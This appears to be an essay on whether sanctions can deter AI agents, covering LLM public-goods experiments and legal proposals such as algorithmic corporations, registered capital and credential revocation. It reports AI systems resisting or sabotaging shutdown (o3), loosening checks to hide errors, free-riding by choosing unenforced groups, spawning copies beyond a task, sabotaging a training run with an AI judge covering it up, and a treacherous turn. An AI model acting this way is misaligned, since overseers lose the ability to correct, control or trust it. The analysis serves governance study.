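| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
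| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell slightly at every model size. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the agents already contributed much more than humans when there was no punishment. The 7B model gave 15.6 of a possible 20 tokens, so it could have added only 4.4, though this limit doesn't explain why the agents' contributions fell.

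The agents also chose whom to punish. At three of the six model sizes (1.5B, 7B and 14B), players who contributed more received more punishment, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. These results therefore can't show that agents ignore punishment aimed at low contributors.

The 32B model provides a better test because it mostly punished low contributors. Each token a player kept brought 0.25 more punishment on average. If that means 0.25 points, the player lost 0.75 tokens to punishment and gained 0.6 by keeping the token, so the incentive to contribute was weak even with this model. Teo warns that the pattern of punishment changed with the wording and needs replication. The software also counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the agents may have punished each other more than the data show.

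Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not consistently change contributions, which is another reason to doubt that the label alone makes agents treat a sanction as a price.

Teo's models also didn't plan backwards from the end of the game. When Teo told the 32B model that a round was the last, it kept contributing as usual at all but one of the randomness settings tested. The AI system in Thompson's enforcement game uses this kind of backward reasoning to work out in advance whether a government will carry out its threat. More capable models may be able to do this, as Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso (2026) in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game of known length. Such agents might take credible threats more seriously, but would also be better at recognising threats that won't be carried out.

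Some agents avoid penalties by joining groups that don't impose them. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) that let agents join either a group that punished free-riders or one with no enforcement. Reasoning models consistently chose the group without enforcement and exploited it. GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

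The reasoning models' choice suggests that they took the sanctions into account, though they may also have expected to earn more in the other group for different reasons. Either way, a sanction does little to restrain an agent that can opt out of it, just as European fines do little to restrain a company that keeps its assets elsewhere. An operator could prevent its agents from opting out by deciding which group they join, but it has no reason to if it profits from free-riding.

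## Whether an AI system can itself be penalised

An AI agent can break a rule that its owner wanted it to obey. Fining the owner then punishes someone who may have been careful and unable to predict what the agent would do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this with a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. The paper therefore argues that the law should be able to penalise AI agents directly.

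Penalising an AI system itself would be a large legal change. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that every legal system that had ruled on the question classed AI systems as objects, which have no duties of their own. A legislature could make an AI system liable, as legislatures did long ago with companies, but this would deter the system only if the prospect of a penalty changed its behaviour.

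### What deterring an AI system would require

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop, and its owner has told it to sell as much as possible over the coming year. It could increase sales by posting fake reviews. A threat to close the shop for a month might deter it, because closure would reduce the sales it is working towards. The agent doesn't have to feel anything about closure for the threat to work. Arbel and colleagues also use "goal" in a behavioural sense, in which a system has a goal if it adapts its actions to bring about some result.

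The threat fails if the agent's task ends before the penalty takes effect. If the owner asked it only to clear today's stock, closing the shop next month would not set back its goal. The penalty must also fall on the agent that posted the reviews, or on one that shares its goal. The agent must know about the threat when it decides whether to post them. Someone must also be able to close the shop and, as in Thompson's model, still prefer to do so after the violation.

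Obeying also has to spare the agent the loss. Say that a year of running the shop is worth 100 points towards the agent's goal, fake reviews would add 20 points immediately, and the owner will certainly shut the agent down if it posts them. If there is a 90% chance that the owner will replace it with a newer model anyway, obeying is worth only 10 points on average, so the agent posts the reviews. If that chance is 10%, obeying is worth 90 points and the agent obeys. In general, it obeys if

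(p − r) × V ≥ g,

where V is the value of continuing, g is the gain from the violation, p is the chance of losing V after a violation, and r is the chance of losing it despite obeying. A threat to shut down a system that expects shutdown in any case has almost no force.

### Why today's agents mostly don't meet these conditions

DeBardeleben calls the difference between people and AI systems "accountability asymmetry". In one of his examples, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical check, but this might hide an error in the physics. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. The agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. An agent might predict that loosening the check will hide the error and do it anyway because its operator rewards it for finishing.

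DeBardeleben adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A language model often keeps no memory from one request to the next unless a developer stores it in other software. An agent might also exist for only ten minutes, while a court might take two years to decide a claim against it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the economics of delegation, which studies how to make an agent act in its principal's interests. Bonuses and fines influence human agents because people want money, but AI agents pursue whatever goals their training and instructions give them. A developer could make an AI agent care about its own finances, but Kolt warns that this might create the conflict of interest that such incentives are supposed to solve. A purchasing agent with its own fund might reject a deal that is good for its client because the deal puts the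 fund at risk.

Kolt also thinks the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. A customer-service agent may give wrong information because it has never encountered a similar question. A penalty can't deter a mistake the agent doesn't detect, though it might lead the agent to check its answers more often.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic because they think agents already respond to obstacles. An agent that finds its hardware too slow, for example, may move its work to a cloud service. They infer that an agent would respond in the same way to a legal penalty that made its task harder. Experiments with purchasing assistants give this some support, since larger fines mostly increased compliance, but the agent's employer would have paid those fines.

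The case for penalising an AI agent requires only that the agent has a task a sanction can obstruct, not that it has a personal future to protect. A penalty could therefore work even if DeBardeleben is right that the agent has no personal stake. The length of the task matters more, because a court has time to act against an agent that manages a factory's stock for years but not against one that books a flight.

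### Copies and fresh credentials

*How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case set in 2030. A user asks an AI system to speed up a slow internet connection, and it creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

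It is hard to find a responsible human in this case, and to deter the agents themselves, a court would also have to work out which of them share goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame when Betty breaks the law, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If each twin is as happy about her sister's success as her own, punishing one achieves little, and Anna may confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free.

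The effect of shutting down one copy of an AI system depends on the copy's goal. If 100 copies work towards the same result, shutting down the one that broke a rule sets the result back by about 1%. If each copy's goal is to do the work itself, shutdown defeats that copy's goal completely. Penalising all 100 would set a shared result back further, but it would also affect copies that obeyed, which gives every copy less reason to obey next time.

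Nobody can reliably tell from the outside which case applies. In a Palisade Research experiment cited by Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said they were the only copy and would never run again. This is some evidence that the survival of copies affects a model's behaviour, though the dramatic wording may itself have had an effect.

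An agent may also escape a penalty by changing its identity. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that people can't easily replace their faces, fingerprints and relationships, whereas a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which an owner sets up to carry on a failed firm's business without its debts.

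Revoking an agent's identity may penalise it by no more than the price of a new one. If a new registration costs $50, revocation is a $50 penalty. Leibo and colleagues suggest discouraging replacement by requiring a deposit for each identity, putting new agents on probation, and tracking which agent created which, so that a copy could inherit its predecessor's record.

### Why retraining and shutdown are not deterrence

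Developers can already retrain an AI model, restrict its tools or shut it down after an incident. DeBardeleben argues that these measures are engineering controls, although they resemble punishment. Retraining changes the system and shutdown removes it, so both prevent further harm without deterring the system, even if it never expected them.

A system that obeys a rule against fraud only to avoid a penalty would start breaking it if the system learned that nobody would enforce it any more. A system that retraining has successfully turned against fraud would still avoid it. Where training works, it is better than deterrence because it doesn't depend on catching violations. The case for penalties is that developers can't yet train systems reliably enough to do without a second safeguard.

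The prospect of retraining could deter a system that has lasting goals and foresees that retraining would change them. But such a system could protect its goals by obeying or by hiding its violations, and hiding them may be easier. The same is true of people who face prison, though prison doesn't usually threaten to replace what they care about.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems private-law rights would help deter them. As Leibo and colleagues summarise the argument, an AI system without property has nothing to lose, but sanctions can deter one that owns something, as they can deter people and companies.

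A game with invented payoffs illustrates why this might work. Humans and a powerful AI system with different goals can each keep the peace or attack. Humans attack by shutting the system down, and the system attacks by taking away their ability to shut it down. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI system's.

| No rights | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
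| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets one point more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both kept the peace.

Now suppose the AI system can own what it earns and enforce contracts. It can sell its work to humans and spend the proceeds on its own goals, so peace brings gains from trade and is worth 6 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side wants to attack first if it trusts the other. If either expects an attack, however, it still does better by attacking. Write q for the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is worthwhile if

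6q ≥ 4q + (1 − q),

or when q is at least one in three. Rights alone don't guarantee peace in this game, because each side also needs some assurance about the other. A government that regularly confiscated the earnings of law-abiding AI systems would remove their reason to keep the peace. The result also depends on the AI system needing human trade. If it could do everything itself, peace would be worth about 3 to it again, and it would prefer to attack.

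### One claim against an algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose holding this property in an algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It can own money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public registry lists its owners and the cryptographic keys that identify it. An AI manager holds the main key and gives other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.

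A hypothetical algorithmic corporation illustrates how a penalty would work. It resells phone batteries and has $400,000 in the bank and $100,000 in prepaid computing power. One of its agents sells a batch to a repair shop and falsely states that a laboratory has tested it. The batteries catch fire and cause $300,000 of damage.

The sale carries a digital signature, which the shop checks against the registry to find the corporation, even though the selling agent ceased to exist minutes after the sale. The shop sues the corporation. Its manager can't argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat every action taken with a valid credential as the corporation's own. The court awards $300,000. If the corporation doesn't pay, the court orders its bank to hand over the money. Paying leaves the corporation with $200,000, so its manager can't buy as many batteries or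 run as many agents. The corporation also has a reason to require approval before any agent makes a safety claim.

The prospect of this loss could have prevented the sale. Suppose a laboratory test costs $20,000 and an untested batch has a 10% chance of causing the fire. If the fire is certain to lead to a lawsuit, skipping the test costs the corporation $30,000 on average, so a manager that wants to preserve its resources orders the test. If the corporation had only $100,000 to lose, skipping the test would cost it $10,000 on average, and the manager would not order the test, as Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies predicts.

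A legal claim is easy to trace to an AI agent that signed a contract, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is unlikely to leave its credential behind. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration can't protect strangers, so they would eventually require AI agents acting in public to use algorithmic corporations. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities. Investigators might then trace an intruder through its payments for computing power, but only if it bought that power from a company that follows the rules.

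#### Would these corporations behave like single agents?

Arbel and colleagues think algorithmic corporations would also solve the copying problem. A manager would share full control only with AI systems it trusted to pursue the same goals, since any other system could waste the corporation's money or commit a violation that the corporation would have to pay for. Managers that chose badly would lose their resources, and their corporations would close. Each surviving corporation would act as if it had one coherent set of goals, so a court would not have to work out how many agents it contained.

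This proposal cleverly avoids a question that nobody knows how to answer. But competition favours profitable corporations, which aren't always the ones that obey the law. If only one battery fire in ten led to a successful lawsuit, skipping the $20,000 test would cost an average of $3,000, so careless corporations would grow faster than careful ones. The proposal therefore needs effective courts and investigators before competition can improve anyone's behaviour.

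### Registered capital and the Roman slave's fund

Leibo and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which AI agents would have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. They base this on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability for the slave's business was limited to the value of the fund.

Whether such a fund deters the agent depends on what the money is for. The battery corporation needs its money to do its work, so losing the money sets that work back. If an agent's owner instead puts $50,000 in an escrow account that the agent never touches, a court can seize the deposit without affecting the agent's task. The owner loses $50,000 and has a reason to supervise the agent better. With an escrow deposit, the agent has something to lose only if it can't operate again until someone replaces the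 money.

The hardest case is an agent without an owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and continues after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize when its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. Alexander and colleagues reply that suing a ship lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, as in an 1828 American case against 422 casks of wine. The suit doesn't make the ship a legal person or responsible for anything.

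The comparison with ships is also weak on deterrence. Seizing ships encourages shipowners to be careful because they want to keep their ships, whereas no owner loses money when an ownerless agent's funds are seized. The seizure could compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if its goals depended on those funds.

### Empty shells and owners who take the money

A company with 1,000 agents could put each one in a separate algorithmic corporation with $10,000, in the same way that it can use poorly funded subsidiaries.

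Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless limit owners' liability by default, partly to encourage people to use the new form. They point out that courts could still make owners pay if a corporation had too little capital, or if its owners mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Humans who ordered the harm or built the system negligently would also remain liable. If these rules proved too weak, Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability for owners, even unlimited liability.

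They also expect the cost of registering and funding each corporation to discourage people from creating too many, and note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. This comparison is not very reassuring, because AI agents could probably handle the paperwork for thousands of corporations cheaply. A minimum capital requirement that rises with the agent's authority would be a better safeguard, so that an agent that can sign million-dollar contracts would need far more capital than one that can spend $100.

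An owner can also empty a corporation legitimately by taking its profits. Courts can reverse some transfers made to avoid paying creditors, which helps victims, but the AI manager loses the resources whether a court seizes them or the owner withdraws them. If it expects the owner to take everything at the end of the year, it has little reason to avoid a penalty due the year after. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the corporation's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. This would give the manager a reason to obey only if the owner kept to the arrangement.

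### Would a stake in the future make AI systems harder to control?

DeBardeleben warns that a system with strong reasons to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide defects to keep its authority. Trying to make punishment work could then leave operators with a system better at evading them. In his view, penalties would help only if the enforcer could impose them reliably without giving the system new reasons to escape control.

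Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of shutdown. If an AI system's goals depend on its corporation, a copy of the system would have less reason to resist being switched off, because the corporation would keep its property and contracts and the copy's work would continue. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces, partly to reduce the risk that models will resist shutdown. That promise can help only if preserving the weights also preserves what the system is trying to achieve.

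Neither arrangement helps much when a government needs to close the whole corporation or stop a model permanently, which is when resistance would be most dangerous. Arbel and colleagues concede that their proposal is incomplete, since individual copies may still act to keep themselves running.

Hidden defects are also a problem. If the battery corporation's manager discovers that an earlier batch is dangerous, it has the same reason to stay silent as a developer whose incident no outsider has noticed. An AI system with no stake in the money might report the defect because it was instructed to.

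### Good behaviour until the system is too strong

An AI system might obey only while humans can punish it. People who study AI risk use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops obeying. Letting the system own property could make this worse by giving it resources that it can later use against the people who granted them.

Arbel and colleagues reply that a system with dangerous goals would look for resources anyway. If it can earn them lawfully, it has less reason to steal them, and the government can see what it owns. They also expect other algorithmic corporations to help stop an attack, because those corporations would profit from trade and have an interest in preserving legal order.

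Wealth can make a corporation easier or harder to deter. Suppose a corporation with $10 billion could steal another $5 billion, but would lose all $15 billion if the government punished it. It would obey the law if the chance of punishment was above one in three. If it had $40 billion of its own to lose, it would obey if the chance was above one in nine. A richer corporation is therefore easier to deter, unless its wealth also helps it avoid punishment. If it could use the money to influence politicians or to run its own data centres beyond the reach of any court, the chance of punishment might fall faster than the threshold.

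Other AI systems may not reliably help enforce penalties either. DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment at Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A thousand corporations run by copies of the same model might similarly fail to act against one another.

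Growing AI wealth could also leave humans with less economic power, even if every AI system obeyed the law. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps to a few technology companies. Governments could tax algorithmic corporations and share the money with people who lose their jobs. They could also license the corporations and let only those with a good record grow large.

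These measures would depend on voters and governments keeping enough power to use them. A limit on how much each corporation may own would be easier to enforce while the corporations are small. But the limit would reduce what a penalty can take away, so it should probably be well above the amount needed to deter ordinary violations.

### Cutting off credentials, network access and compute

Some sanctions work by cutting an AI agent off from services it needs. A registry can revoke the agent's credentials, so that banks and other businesses refuse to deal with it. Network operators can block its access, and data centres can stop selling it computing power. Leibo and colleagues suggest that companies that provide large language models could check each agent against a list of sanctions before answering its requests. They compare the result to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the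 law's protection from an offender.

These sanctions stop an incompetent agent as well as a deceitful one. If an agent keeps paying the wrong invoices, revoking its access to the bank account stops the payments, whatever its goals are. An operator can also revoke one agent's permissions while the rest of the corporation carries on.

Revoking an AI agent's credentials incapacitates the agent more than it deters it, because revocation takes away its ability to act whatever it decides. The threat of revocation deters an agent only if the agent has a lasting goal, knows the rule and can't easily get new credentials. The threat will often deter the operator more. If an agent earns its operator $10,000 a day, a 30-day suspension costs the operator $300,000.

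Cutting off all access also removes marginal deterrence, because the agent has nothing more to lose. A smaller cut could preserve some of that deterrence. A regulator might reduce an agent's spending limit from $10,000 to $100, or halve its computing power, and restore the original level after three months without a violation. Leibo and colleagues cite research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that institutions with a range of sanctions were more likely to manage shared resources well.

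All of these sanctions depend on the companies that control access. An agent built on an open-weight model can run on private hardware without a model provider. Arbel and colleagues also expect some sellers to avoid checking credentials because they prefer anonymous customers, so they suggest that businesses that fail to check should share liability for the harm. The penalty would then fall on humans and companies, which can already be sued.

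Revoking an AI system's access is less effective when the system acts quickly. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Over two and a half days, that is nearly 300 an hour, so a regulator that cut off access within an hour could still be hundreds of actions too late. He would instead separate the agent that proposes an action from whoever approves it, and keep new work in a restricted environment until someone has reviewed it. Requiring approval before an agent can reach another company's servers works even if the agent is indifferent to penalties, as long as the restriction holds, but in the July attack the restriction failed.
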